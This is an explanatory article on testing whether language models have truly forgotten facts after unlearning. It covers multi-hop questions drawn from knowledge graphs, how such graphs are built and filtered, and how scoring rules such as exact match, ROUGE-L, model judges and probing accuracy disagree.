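# Testing whether language models have forgotten facts with questions drawn from knowledge graphs

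## Why a direct question cannot show that a fact is forgotten

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information, without retraining it from scratch. In large language models, the programs behind chatbots, that information is usually text or facts from the training data. The model stores them across billions of numerical weights, so engineers cannot find a single fact and delete it like a row in a database. After any attempt at unlearning, someone therefore has to check whether it worked, usually by asking the model questions.

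A model often retains a fact even when it no longer answers a direct question about it. For example, a model that used to name a company's chief executive may now reply that it does not know, yet still reveal the fact when asked indirectly. Researchers have therefore begun to draw their questions from graphs of connected facts, which show other ways to ask about the same fact.

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", and the California Consumer Privacy Act also gives them deletion rights. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) gives two other motives: rights-holders want copyrighted text, code and images removed from models, and safety researchers want to remove hazardous material such as step-by-step instructions for making explosives or pathogens. The legal pressure is real but unsettled.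 *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 and that a court later overturned the decision. Several newspapers have also sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyrighted content. Graphs of facts suit the privacy case best because it concerns facts about people, whereas newspapers want to protect their wording, and instructions for making a pathogen are more a procedure than a fact about somebody.

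The clean way to make a model forget would be to delete the offending documents and train it again. For a large model, this takes too much computation to be practical, and it would have to be repeated for every request. Xu and colleagues also point out that a request to forget a fact need not identify any training records, and the fact may come from records that nobody has traced. Developers therefore use approximate methods. Under the strict standard, the weights after unlearning should still follow the same probability distribution as weights trained without the data. Good behaviour on a finite list of questions does not prove that a model meets this standard, so a test made of questions can only provide evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on the questions.

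### A small graph of facts

The tests break knowledge into triples, facts written as subject, relation, object. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, use two that make a convenient start:

- (Tesla, chief executive, Elon Musk)
- (Elon Musk, place of birth, Pretoria)

Two more will be useful:

- (Pretoria, country, South Africa)
- (SpaceX, chief executive, Elon Musk)

Together these triples form a small knowledge graph, a network in which the entities are points and the relations are labelled links between them. Suppose the first triple is the target fact, which the model must forget. A probe is any question that testers then ask the model to find out what it still retains. Testers can draw several probes from this graph.

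| Probe | Triples it draws on | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the chief executive of Tesla? | Tesla–Musk | Model fails |
| Where was Tesla's chief executive born? | Tesla–Musk, Musk–Pretoria | Model fails |
| Where was Elon Musk born? | Musk–Pretoria | Model still answers |
| Who is the chief executive of SpaceX? | SpaceX–Musk | Model still answers |

The first row is the direct question, which gives the subject and relation of the target fact and asks for the object. The second is a multi-hop question because answering it requires joining two triples, each counting as one hop. How to treat the last two rows depends on how narrow the request is. If Musk asked for all his personal information to be removed, as in the scenario Choi and colleagues imagine, his birthplace would become a target too.

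A direct question is a weak test because it closely resembles the training used to remove the fact. To remove the first triple, a developer typically trains the model against a sentence such as "The CEO of Tesla is Elon Musk", or against the direct question and its answer. If the model then fails to answer that question, this shows only that the training changed its response to those words. Xu and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the information recoverable, and a refusal could result from either.

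### Through the fact and around it

A forgotten fact can survive in two ways, and they call for different probes.

A question may rely on the target fact without asking for it directly. "Where was Tesla's chief executive born?" never mentions Musk, but the natural way to answer it is to identify Musk and then recall that he was born in Pretoria. If the model answers "Pretoria", it is probably still using the link between Tesla and Musk. In an example from *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a model says after unlearning that it does not know who wrote *The Shining*, but answers "Stephen King" when asked who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance.

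A right answer isn't conclusive, because a model can reach it without using the middle link. It might have learned "Tesla's South African-born boss" as a stock phrase, for example. The risk grows when the final answer is broad. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned Tom Cruise's country of citizenship and is then asked which continent that country is in. The model could correctly answer "North America" just by associating Cruise with Hollywood.

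The other possibility is that the model has lost the target fact but kept a supporting path, a chain of other facts from which the target follows. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a woman's husband is also a child's father, which implies that she is the child's mother. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a model may lose "Mount Fuji is a volcano" but keep both "Mount Fuji has a crater at the summit" and "craters are formed by volcanic activity".

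Supporting paths do not have to be conclusive. For a fact like the Tesla one, Wei and colleagues list clues that someone is a chief executive: the person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these proves the title, but together they leave little doubt. The model does not have to do the reasoning itself, because a person can extract the clues one by one and combine them.

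Wu and colleagues use "deep unlearning" for the stronger goal of forgetting a fact so that it also cannot be deduced from the facts the model keeps. This goal can conflict with the rule that Yang and colleagues use to judge a method. Their rule links each question to the triples behind it. The model should fail the question if any of those triples was meant to be forgotten, and otherwise answer as before. In the family example, the model should still answer the question about the woman's husband, since that triple was never a target. Deep unlearning, however, requires the model to forget either the husband or the father as well, because otherwise it can still deduce the mother. A method can therefore pass one test by doing what the other counts as an error, so whether a fact counts as forgotten depends on which test is chosen.

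The choice matters in practice because recent models can still reach a fact indirectly after unlearning. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) unlearned 100 facts about the Harry Potter novels from Google's open model Gemma 4 31B and measured how much this also weakened the supporting paths, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (every path broken). When they trained against only these facts, using a common method that also rehearses retained data, the score was 0.387.

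### The common methods

The same handful of unlearning methods turns up in nearly all of these experiments. Most of those that alter the weights minimise a sum of two terms:

total loss = *a* × (forgetting loss on the target data) + *b* × (ordinary loss on retained data)

A loss is a number that training reduces, and *a* and *b* set the balance between the terms. The methods differ mainly in the first term.

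Gradient ascent is the crudest of three approaches to unlearning. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable, and gradient ascent reverses this procedure on the text to be forgotten. It has no built-in stopping point and easily ruins the model's general use of language. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a drop-in fix. NPO treats the target answers as examples of bad responses and lowers their probability relative to the original model. The push on each example weakens as its probability falls, which makes training more stable. The third approach, preference training, teaches the model to favour "I don't know" over the old answer, usually through direct preference optimisation (DPO).

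To make a model forget with task vectors, the developer trains a copy of it further on the material to be forgotten, records how the weights change, and subtracts that change from the original model's weights.

In-context instructions do not change the model's weights. The prompt in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) includes the statement that the model will forget whatever appears after a special marker and will be unable to answer questions about it. This method suits people who can use a model but cannot retrain it. By design, it only suppresses the knowledge, which is available again once the instruction is removed.

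Many of these methods include the second term of the sum, added training on retained data, and it is close to necessary. Choi and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and checked how often the right object was still the model's first choice. Without this training, the figure fell from 99.2% to 12.1% for the target facts, but it also fell to 12.4% for facts the model was supposed to keep, which means the model had collapsed. With it, the model kept 92.5% of those other facts, but also 66.8% of the targets. So even the direct question often shows that a method tuned to spare the rest of the model has failed to remove many of the target facts.

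### From editing facts to forgetting them

Unlearning researchers borrowed the use of questions drawn from knowledge graphs from a related field, knowledge editing, which replaces a fact in a model with a newer one. Early knowledge-editing tests checked whether the model recalled the new fact and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. In 2023 two groups objected that these tests ignored other facts that follow from the edited one.

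In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of questions two to four hops long from Wikidata, a public database of triples. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change as well. They edited GPT-J, a small open model, with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one layer. The edited model recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 40.5% before editing.

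Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, cast the net wider. They define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that a model must add, alter or delete to stay consistent with it, and their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers about 5,000 edits and looks up to two hops away. Take an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. Four of its six kinds of test look for things that should change:

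- logical consequences (the new sibling now has Prince as a sibling)
- facts reached through the new object (the professions of Prince's siblings)
- facts reached from another subject (the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince)
- the same fact under another name (Prince Rogers Nelson)

The other two tests check that the edit has not changed facts it should leave alone. Prince should still have his existing siblings and the same mother. The editing methods that rewrote weights did poorly on most of these tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt did best.

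Editing methods have improved since then. *MIRAGE* (2026), a system that retrieves documents at each step of its reasoning, correctly answers 73.28% of the questions in an edited MQuAKE set, close to the 76.10% that a plain model achieves on the unedited benchmark. Little of this progress applies to forgetting, because retrieval can add a new fact to a model's input but cannot remove the old one from its weights.

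The scoring used in editing tests does not carry over to tests of forgetting either. After an edit, the right answer is the new one, so a model that still names Johnson's wife and a model that produces gibberish both get zero. In a test of forgetting, the first model fails and the second passes, so a collapsed model can get full marks unless testers also check what it was meant to keep. The direction of search can differ too. Wang and colleagues describe editing tests as running forward from a changed premise to its consequences, whereas deep unlearning has to work backward from the target fact to the premises that support it.

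Choi and colleagues converted MQuAKE into a test of forgetting. They discarded its new facts, kept the original ones, marked a share of the triples for forgetting, and expected the model to fail every multi-hop question with a marked triple in its chain. After NPO with added training on retained data, Llama's first choice was right for 66.8% of the target facts when asked directly and for 90.0% of the multi-hop questions that pass through them, against 98.1% before unlearning. Judged on the direct questions alone, the method had removed about a third of the target facts, but accuracy on the multi-hop questions had fallen by only 8.1 percentage points.

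However, longer questions do not always expose more leftover knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of its original accuracy that the same Llama model lost on each kind of question. With NPO, the model lost 71.9% on direct questions and 60.6% on questions that follow a chain of facts, so the chains again exposed more leftover knowledge. With gradient ascent, it lost 72.0% on direct questions and 82.8% on chains. The model fails a chain question if it has lost any fact in the chain, and a method that does broad damage will erase many facts it was not meant to target.

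## Where the graph comes from

The Tesla graph has four triples, few enough to write by hand. A real test needs hundreds or thousands, and their source matters because a test can only find remaining knowledge that its graph leads to. Some testers download their triples from a public database. Others extract them from the text the model must forget, or question the model at length before unlearning and record its answers.

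### Public databases

The quickest option is to download an existing graph. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark for forgetting facts, takes triples from Wikidata, as does the test that Choi and colleagues made from MQuAKE. *GONE* also uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations between concepts, and turns all its triples into direct, reworded and multi-hop questions. Wei and colleagues use YAGO3-10, which combines material from Wikipedia, Wikidata and the dictionary-like database WordNet. It holds over a million triples about 123,182 entities, and they search it up to three hops from each target fact.

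A public database gives every model the same questions, which makes results easy to compare, and its names and relations are already tidy. But it is also narrow, with only 37 types of relation and fewer than ten triples per entity on average in YAGO3-10. "Attends board meetings", one of the clues that point to a chief executive, has no obvious place among those relation types. A bigger gap is that most people who might invoke a right to be forgotten are not in Wikipedia, and a model may have learned about them from a court record or an old forum post.

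A database also contains many facts that a given model never learned. If the model could not name a minor footballer's birthplace before unlearning, it will still fail the question afterward, and a careless tester will count that failure as successful forgetting.

### Asking the model itself

Shah and colleagues avoid both problems by building the graph from the model's own answers. The tester starts with only a seed entity, such as Stephen King, and proceeds as follows.

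1. Ask about the seed. A standard prompt produces questions from ten angles, including the entity's closest relationships, controversies and lesser-known facts, and the model answers them.
2. Split the answers into triples. "Stephen King is an author from Maine, best known for writing The Shining" becomes (Stephen King, is, an author), (Stephen King, lives in, Maine) and (Stephen King, wrote, The Shining). Where a fact can be turned round, the prompt asks for both directions.
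3. Expand breadth-first. The tester asks about every entity one link from the seed before moving on to those two links away. Asking about *The Shining* brings in its protagonist, Jack Torrance, and the year 1977.
4. Merge aliases. The model has to say whether "Stephen King" is the same as "Stephen Edwin King", and if it confidently agrees, the two points become one. The spare name remains useful for rewording questions later.
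5. Drop irrelevant nodes. The model rates each triple's relevance to the seed from 0 to 10, which removes generic entries such as "books". It also marks the links that ought to disappear when the seed is unlearned.

The last step is the most debatable, because the model under test helps to decide what it should forget.

Step 3 would soon get out of hand without a limit. King yields about 58 entities, and if each of those yielded 58 more, the third round alone would add over 190,000. Shah and colleagues therefore shrink each round by a decay factor α. If the first round gives *b*₀ nodes, round *i* (counting from zero) gives

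*bᵢ* = *b*₀ × αⁱ

and the total up to round *d* is

*N* = *b*₀ × (1 − α^(*d*+1)) / (1 − α)

With *b*₀ = 57.6 and α = 0.8, the numbers come out like this:

| Depth | Round *i* | New nodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 46.1 | 103.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 36.9 | 140.5 |

These totals match the averages that Shah and colleagues report for the people in RWKU, a benchmark of 13,131 questions about 200 celebrities. King himself brings in 58 entities, but after that each entity brings in an average of 0.8 new ones. Going deeper would therefore add little, since the total can never pass 57.6 / 0.2 = 288 nodes. The graph also gets thinner with distance from King, which leaves fewer entities for the longer chain questions.

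Every node requires at least three calls to a model, to elicit facts, extract triples and check aliases. That comes to about 173 calls at depth 1 and 422 at depth 3. The actual number ranged from 228 to 1,942 per entity, because dense graphs require more alias checks and failed calls have to be repeated. The tester builds the graph once for each pair of model and entity and can then use it to compare any number of unlearning methods.

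To find out what their graphs miss, Shah and colleagues compared them with the questions in RWKU and in TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about invented authors. They had GPT-4o-mini reduce each benchmark question to an entity and a relation, and then looked for a matching triple in the graph. The graphs covered 10,256 of the RWKU questions (78%) and 2,636 of the TOFU questions (66%). This count is generous, because a graph with just one of Hina Ameen's books counts as covering "What are some of the books Hina Ameen has written?" Bigger graphs did not close the gap, as the overlap stopped rising at an average of 143 nodes for RWKU and 36 for TOFU. Nobody has a complete list of what the model knows, so the comparison only shows how much of these two benchmarks the graphs cover, and how much of the model's knowledge they cover is unknown.

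Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits famous subjects. A model readily generates text about Stephen King, but its answers about novel protein compounds or cybersecurity threats tend to be inconsistent. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem because their test exposes failed unlearning by eliciting hidden knowledge, yet they can build it only from knowledge that is fairly easy to elicit. The procedure is also partly random, so a second run on the same entity will produce a somewhat different graph.

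Persistent questioning recovers more facts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, use it to compile the list of facts a model should forget. They ask about a person five times, split the answers into triples, and break up any triple that contains several facts. They then ask follow-up questions, such as the publication year of a book named in an earlier answer, until the model gives an "I don't know" answer. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) similarly prompts the model for facts about a target and then about its neighbours, one hop at a time.

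However, a model asked for more detail may make things up. Kim and colleagues guard against this by generating five new answers to each question and discarding the fact if most of them contradict it. A falsehood that the model repeats consistently still passes. This is intentional, because the model would give a user the same answer. When they tested the full procedure on the fictional authors in TOFU, 54% of the facts it produced were still absent from the material used to train the model on those authors, compared with 91% for simple free recall. A graph built from a model's answers can therefore be incomplete and also contain many invented facts.

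Wang and colleagues could measure the incompleteness against a second graph, made from the Harry Potter novels. They found 828 valid supporting paths using only Gemma 4 31B's responses, and these covered 76% of the target facts. The graph from the novels gave 2,794 paths for the same model and covered every target. The gap was smaller for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, whose responses gave 2,218 paths and covered 91% of the targets, compared with 3,197 paths from the novels' graph. The novels' graph was guaranteed to cover every target because they had chosen the facts with the most supporting paths in it, but that does not explain why Gemma's responses led to fewer than a third as many paths.

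### Starting from the text to be forgotten

Some requests concern documents instead of people. In MUSE, a widely used unlearning benchmark, one task is to forget the Harry Potter novels while keeping what a fan wiki says about them. The other is to forget BBC articles published before August 2023. Questioning the model helps little here, because its answer about Harry's school could come from either the novels or the wiki. Shah and colleagues had to take starting entities from MUSE's own questions to apply their method to the Harry Potter task.

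Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, build the graph from the documents. Their system is called LUCID, and it went by the name HANKER in an earlier version, *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning* (2025). It makes one graph from the text to be forgotten and another from the text to be retained, using REBEL, a small language model specialised in extracting triples. It then deletes from the first graph every triple that also appears in the second:

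test graph = forget graph − (forget graph ∩ retain graph)

The language model DeepSeek-V3 receives each remaining triple with the passage it came from and writes up to five questions with answers. The News articles yielded 24,763 facts, of which 16,912 remained after the deletion and produced 69,609 questions. The Books text yielded 41,123 facts, of which 27,254 remained and produced 111,855 questions.

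Deleting the duplicates matters because roughly a third of the facts in each text to be forgotten were also in the text to be retained, and a model should still answer questions about those facts. Jiang and colleagues checked the effect on News by scoring the same unlearned models with and without the duplicates. They used ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears in the reply, and a second model that judges whether the two agree in meaning. Leaving the duplicates in raised the ROUGE scores by 20% to 26% and the agreement scores by 32% to 35%. For the model unlearned with task vectors, ROUGE was 0.28 with duplicates and 0.22 without.

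Higher scores here mean that the model remembers more, so duplicates make forgetting look less complete than it is. (Jiang and colleagues state the opposite at one point, but their results clearly support this reading.) With duplicates included, the task-vector model fully reproduced the answer to 18,166 of 126,224 questions, and without them to 4,853 of 69,609. It could therefore answer 24% of the removed questions but only 7% of the rest.

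The cleaning is rough, however. It only catches triples that match exactly, so a fact about "Hogwarts" in the novels and the same fact about "Hogwarts School" in the wiki would count as different. It also compares only triples, but the model is tested with questions, which can ask about facts that aren't in the triple. The sample in DeepSeek's instructions starts from a triple that links Lent to the Greek Orthodox Church, but one of its two example questions asks how long Lent lasts, with "40 days" as the answer. Nobody has checked whether the retained text includes that answer.

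Extraction is the less reliable step. Jiang and colleagues inspected 100 random passages from each dataset and rated the accuracy of the triples at 0.76 for News and only 0.61 for Books. They rated the finished answers' consistency with the passage higher, at 0.91 for News and 0.84 for Books, presumably because DeepSeek had the original text and could work around a bad triple.

The number of facts extracted from a text also depends heavily on the extraction method. Wang and colleagues extracted 4,122 triples from the seven Harry Potter novels, a tenth of the number LUCID extracted from MUSE's Harry Potter text. They used much larger models, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had one check the other's output. They also reduced the count by merging names such as Lily Evans and Lily Potter and combining overlapping relations between the same two characters, then increased it by adding relations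 that the text only implies. Because counts vary this much, any percentage for how much of a text a test covers is relative to one particular graph.

The graph can still reveal a very large gap in a benchmark's coverage. MUSE comes with 100 questions for each task, and Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as covered if both of its entities appeared in one of those questions. Even by this lenient rule, the questions covered only 0.78% of the News facts and 7.11% of the Books facts. Cleaning reduced the number of covered Books facts from 2,922 to 473, which means that about five in six of the facts that MUSE's Harry Potter questions touched were also in the fan wiki, where the model was allowed to learn them.

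### The known-fact filter

Whatever its source, a graph will include some facts that the model never learned. The usual remedy is the known-fact filter, which keeps a probe only if the model answered it correctly before unlearning. Shah and colleagues apply the filter even though their graph comes from the model's own answers, because a fact can appear incidentally in a model's answer even if the model fails a question about it.

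A single right answer might be luck, so some testers also require confidence. Wang and colleagues turn each triple into a multiple-choice question with four answers and an "Unknown" option. The model must pick the right answer, and the entropy of its probabilities over the five options must be low:

*H* = −Σ *q* log₂ *q*

where *q* is the probability of each option. Entropy is zero when the model puts everything on one option and rises as it spreads its bets. If the right answer is the favourite and the entropy is below half a bit, that answer has a probability of at least 0.89. Wei and colleagues used an entropy filter as well to pick 200 target facts for each model they tested.

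LUCID has no such filter, and its results on News show the effect of filtering. The table gives the number of questions for which each model's reply contained the whole reference answer.

| Model | MUSE's 100 questions | LUCID's 69,609 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33 | 4,688 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing answers on retained text | 18 | 3,702 |
| NPO, with the same penalty | 19 | 3,780 |
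| NPO, with added training on retained text | 27 | 4,454 |
| Task vectors | 33 | 4,853 |

The untouched model fully answered only 7% of LUCID's questions, and after gradient ascent it fully answered about 5%. Gradient ascent therefore left 79% of the original number of right answers, although the 5% alone would suggest that unlearning had removed 95% of the knowledge. Task vectors removed nothing by this measure, and the number of right answers rose slightly. The strict scoring partly explains the untouched model's low score. When answers were judged more loosely, by meaning, it got 23,605 questions right, which is still only a third of them.

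The measure that Qian and colleagues use, the share of its original accuracy that a model loses, corrects for this without discarding any questions:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after / accuracy before)

For LUCID's gradient ascent counts, this gives 1 − 3,702 / 4,688, or 21% forgotten. The ratio is easy to compute from published totals, but it lets gains on some questions offset losses on others. If the model loses ten correct answers and gains ten others, forget quality is zero. Qian and colleagues got negative values for some methods and question types because accuracy rose. A filter tracks each fact separately, so a newly correct answer cannot cancel out a forgotten one.

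The filter is imperfect, though. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the untouched model should have scored 100% on the filtered questions, but it scored 98.6% on one-hop questions, 97.2% on two-hop questions and 84.1% on three-hop questions. Either its answers varied between runs or passing the filter did not guarantee that it could answer the finished question. Either way, about one in six three-hop questions would have counted as forgotten before any unlearning. Wang and colleagues, who work with supporting paths, keep a path only if every fact on it passes. This ensures that the model knows each fact, but it may still be unable to combine them.

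The filter can also remove too many facts. A model that fails one wording of a question may answer another, so a tester who drops a fact after the first failure loses the chance to detect it later. These tests are supposed to find remaining knowledge, including facts that surface only under certain wordings.

### Why missing facts flatter the result

Filtering handles facts that are in the graph but not in the model. Facts that the model contains but the graph lacks are harder to handle, because the test has no questions about them and so can't reveal that they have survived.

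A small graph is not misleading in itself. If its facts were a random sample of what the model knows, the share still remembered would be about right, with a wider margin of error. A finding that nothing remains is another matter. On Books, the model unlearned with NPO and added training on retained text did not fully reproduce the answer to any of MUSE's questions. The same model fully answered 1,435 of LUCID's 111,855, or 1.3%. At that rate, 100 questions drawn at random from LUCID's would all miss the leftovers about 27% of the time. (The zero should have looked odd anyway, because the judgement of meaning went up from 15 matches to 34.)

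LUCID's larger test found 4,688 right answers in the untouched News model, compared with 33 for MUSE. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a 142-fold increase in detection, but most of the increase comes from asking about 700 times as many questions. A better argument for the larger test is that its results for the methods differ from MUSE's. Gradient ascent cut the number of right answers by 45% on MUSE's questions and by 21% on LUCID's, so it looked about twice as effective on the smaller test. The 45% figure is unreliable, though, because it is based on only 33 right answers.

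Graphs tend to omit facts that no database lists or that the model states only after repeated prompting, so the missing facts are rarely a random sample. Omitting even one supporting path can reverse the test's result. If a target fact follows from four separate paths and the graph contains three, a method that breaks those three will appear to have made the fact impossible to infer, even though the fourth path may still lead to it.

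The problem gets worse when the same graph supplies both the facts to unlearn and the test questions. Kim and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, ten question-and-answer pairs about each of 20 invented authors, along with a larger set about 180 others. They then used gradient ascent to remove five of the ten pairs about each of the 20. After 60 steps, the average probability of the right answer had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312 for the facts listed for removal. For the five left off the list, it had fallen only to 0.624, about as far as for the authors who were not targets (0.658). A tester working from the same list would never have asked about these omitted facts.

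Adding more facts to the list as a precaution can do harm, because training a model to forget something it does not know damages other knowledge instead. In a second run, Kim and colleagues added five facts per author that the model had never seen, and the probability of the right answer for non-target authors dropped to 0.412. The known-fact filter is therefore as useful for choosing what to unlearn as for choosing what to ask.

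## How an answer is scored as remembered or forgotten

A tester needs a rule for deciding from each reply whether the model has forgotten the fact. Most results are based on one of four rules. These can give different results for the same reply, so "60% forgotten" means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

### Four scoring rules

Qian and colleagues give the example of asking a model which sport Hope Solo played as a goalkeeper. The reference answer is "association football", and the model replies "soccer".

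Exact match accepts a reply only if it is identical to the reference, so "soccer" is wrong. ROUGE-L gives partial credit for shared wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Choi and colleagues use the recall version:

ROUGE-L recall = words in the longest shared sequence / words in the reference

"Soccer" shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0 out of 2, but a model judge should accept it. The judge is a second language model that reads the question, the reference and the reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. Some invented replies to the same question show how the rules differ.

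| Reply | Exact match | ROUGE-L recall | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | Wrong | 0 | Correct |
| She played association football | Wrong | 1 | Correct |
| American football | Wrong | 0.5 | Wrong |
| I don't know if it was association football | Wrong | 1 | Depends on its instructions |

The reply in the last row is hard to score. Qian and colleagues instruct their judge to mark a reply as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, so this reply would count as remembering. They also tell the judge to reject replies that consist only of a number, so it would reject a bare year even when the question asks for one.

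Probing accuracy is based on the probabilities the model assigns to a list of possible answers, not on its written reply, so it can detect that a model knows a fact even when it would refuse to answer. The model passes if the right object has the highest probability. Here "association football" would have to be more probable than alternatives such as "basketball" and "ice hockey". A model that would have written "soccer" can still pass, unless "soccer" is also on the list as a competing answer.

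Ranking answers of different lengths takes some care, because every extra word lowers an answer's probability. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, rank answers by their average log probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word):

score = log Pr(answer | question) / number of tokens in the answer

### How far the rules disagree

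Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a probing accuracy of 98.1% on Choi and colleagues' multi-hop questions, but its written answers to the same questions averaged a ROUGE-L of only 29.2 out of 100. The choice of measure therefore affects how much the model appears to have known, and so how much it could be shown to forget. Some of the gap between the scores must come from wording, as with "soccer", and some must arise because recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

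ROUGE-L can also give a wrong answer a high score. Suppose the reference is "Hope Solo played as a goalkeeper in association football" and the model replies "Hope Solo played as a goalkeeper in ice hockey". The reply gets the only fact that matters wrong, yet it shares seven of the nine words and scores 0.78. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) shows, with answers from TOFU, that ROUGE-L gives high scores to false replies phrased like the reference and low scores to true ones phrased differently.

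*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compared ROUGE-L and a model judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human verdicts on 360 questions. The judge matched the human verdicts almost perfectly, while ROUGE-L matched them poorly. Switching from ROUGE to the judge also changed how unlearning methods ranked on RWKU, the benchmark about celebrities.

The choice of judge seems to matter less, at least for simple verdicts. In *REDaCT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o agreed on 94% of 100 replies from unlearned models. *GRACE* (2026) had three open models score replies on six qualities, such as whether the answer leaked and whether the text was coherent. The judges agreed strongly on five and disagreed on the sixth. Agreement is weaker evidence than a comparison with people, because judges can share the same mistakes. (Some testers give judges a harder job, inferring the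 target fact from other facts, which a later section covers.)

### Measuring from the starting point

Under any of these rules, comparing questions of unequal difficulty requires the relative score from the previous section, forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after / accuracy before), as this invented example shows.

| Question type | Right before | Right after | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 direct questions | 90 | 45 | 50% |
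| 100 three-hop questions | 12 | 11 | 8% |

The model has lost half of its direct answers and almost none of its three-hop answers. The "after" column alone would make the three-hop material look far more thoroughly forgotten, because the model gets only 11 of those questions right, compared with 45 of the direct ones.

If the 12 right answers had become 15, forget quality would be 1 − 15/12, or −25%. Qian and colleagues found −54.8% for Llama after applying a method that shifts the model's attention away from key words. The questions asked it to apply a general rule to a particular case, and its accuracy on them had risen by more than half. This does not necessarily mean that the model learned anything about the target. Extra training on retained questions can make a model better at the format. Choi and colleagues suggest something similar for Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model whose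 scores on retained facts rose, probably because it had seen too little of that material before. The ratio also swings widely when the starting number is small, as in the example above, where three lucky answers would produce the −25%.

Evaluators who use the relative score still have to choose a rule. Choi and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-Mini to prefer "I don't know" on the target facts and also trained it on retained facts. The table shows the formula applied to their multi-hop results.

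| Questions | Rule | Before | After | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing through a target fact | Probing accuracy | 81.4 | 91.1 | −12% |
| Passing through a target fact | ROUGE-L | 52.6 | 6.7 | 87% |
| Retained facts only | Probing accuracy | 81.5 | 95.1 | −17% |
| Retained facts only | ROUGE-L | 53.8 | 9.8 | 82% |

So the same model, on the same questions, has either forgotten 87% of the material or become better at it.

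### What can pass for forgetting

In the bottom row of that table, ROUGE-L fell almost as far on the questions the model was supposed to keep answering as on those it was supposed to forget, yet the model still ranked the right objects first. The model has probably learned to say "I don't know" to this sort of question in general. Testers can check for this by counting refusals on retained questions. Singh and colleagues did so for their own method, which trains the model to answer "No idea", and found a refusal or a degenerate answer in 4.2% of 4,000 replies to related questions. Probing accuracy is a useful second check because it bypasses the refusal.

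Unlearning can also make a model collapse, so that it fails questions about the facts it should have kept as well as the target facts. On a set of questions about lesser-known historical events, Singh and colleagues used gradient ascent to reduce a small Llama model's accuracy on the target facts from 76% to 0%, but its accuracy on retained facts also fell, from 60.1% to 0%. Testing retained facts makes this easy to detect, but general exams may not reveal it. On RWKU, gradient ascent lowered another small model, Phi-3-Mini, only from 63.4% to 57.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, yet the same model scored at most 2% on the retained questions. Picking the most probable option does not require producing fluent text, so a model that can no longer hold a conversation can still do reasonably well on such an exam.

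For this reason, Singh and colleagues also have a judge compare the model's replies to ordinary requests with those of the original model:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / all comparisons

A value near 0.5 means that unlearning has not made the replies noticeably worse. The collapsed Phi-3-Mini scored 0.01.

A broken model can also look secure against attempts to recover forgotten knowledge. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on models that handle both images and text. Gradient ascent had the best score for resisting such attempts, 0.881 out of 1, and the worst for general usefulness, 0.066. There was little to recover because the model could barely answer anything.

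A model that fails a question may still answer a paraphrase of it correctly. Singh and colleagues wrote 15 paraphrases of each question and asked each one both alone and after three unrelated questions with their answers. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Compared with asking once, this rule raised measured accuracy on the target facts by up to 43% for unlearned models. It also raised accuracy by 31% for the model that had not undergone unlearning, so much of the increase comes from having more chances to answer. A fair comparison therefore has to apply the same rule before and after unlearning.

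For retained facts, the same group averages over paraphrases instead. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) also does this, on the grounds that a paraphrase can lead the model to an equally valid answer that differs from the reference. The policy is sensible, since a model can give one clumsy reply without having lost the fact, whereas one leak is enough to reveal a secret. However, it puts the percentages for forgotten and retained facts on different scales. Before unlearning, the small Llama model scored 76% on the facts to be forgotten and 60.1% on those to be kept, and part of that difference may come from the scoring.

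Finally, the model may never have been able to answer the question. The known-fact filter and the relative score are meant to account for this. The problem is bigger for multi-hop questions. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 82.9% of Qian and colleagues' direct questions but only 65.8% of their multi-hop ones.

### What can pass for remembering

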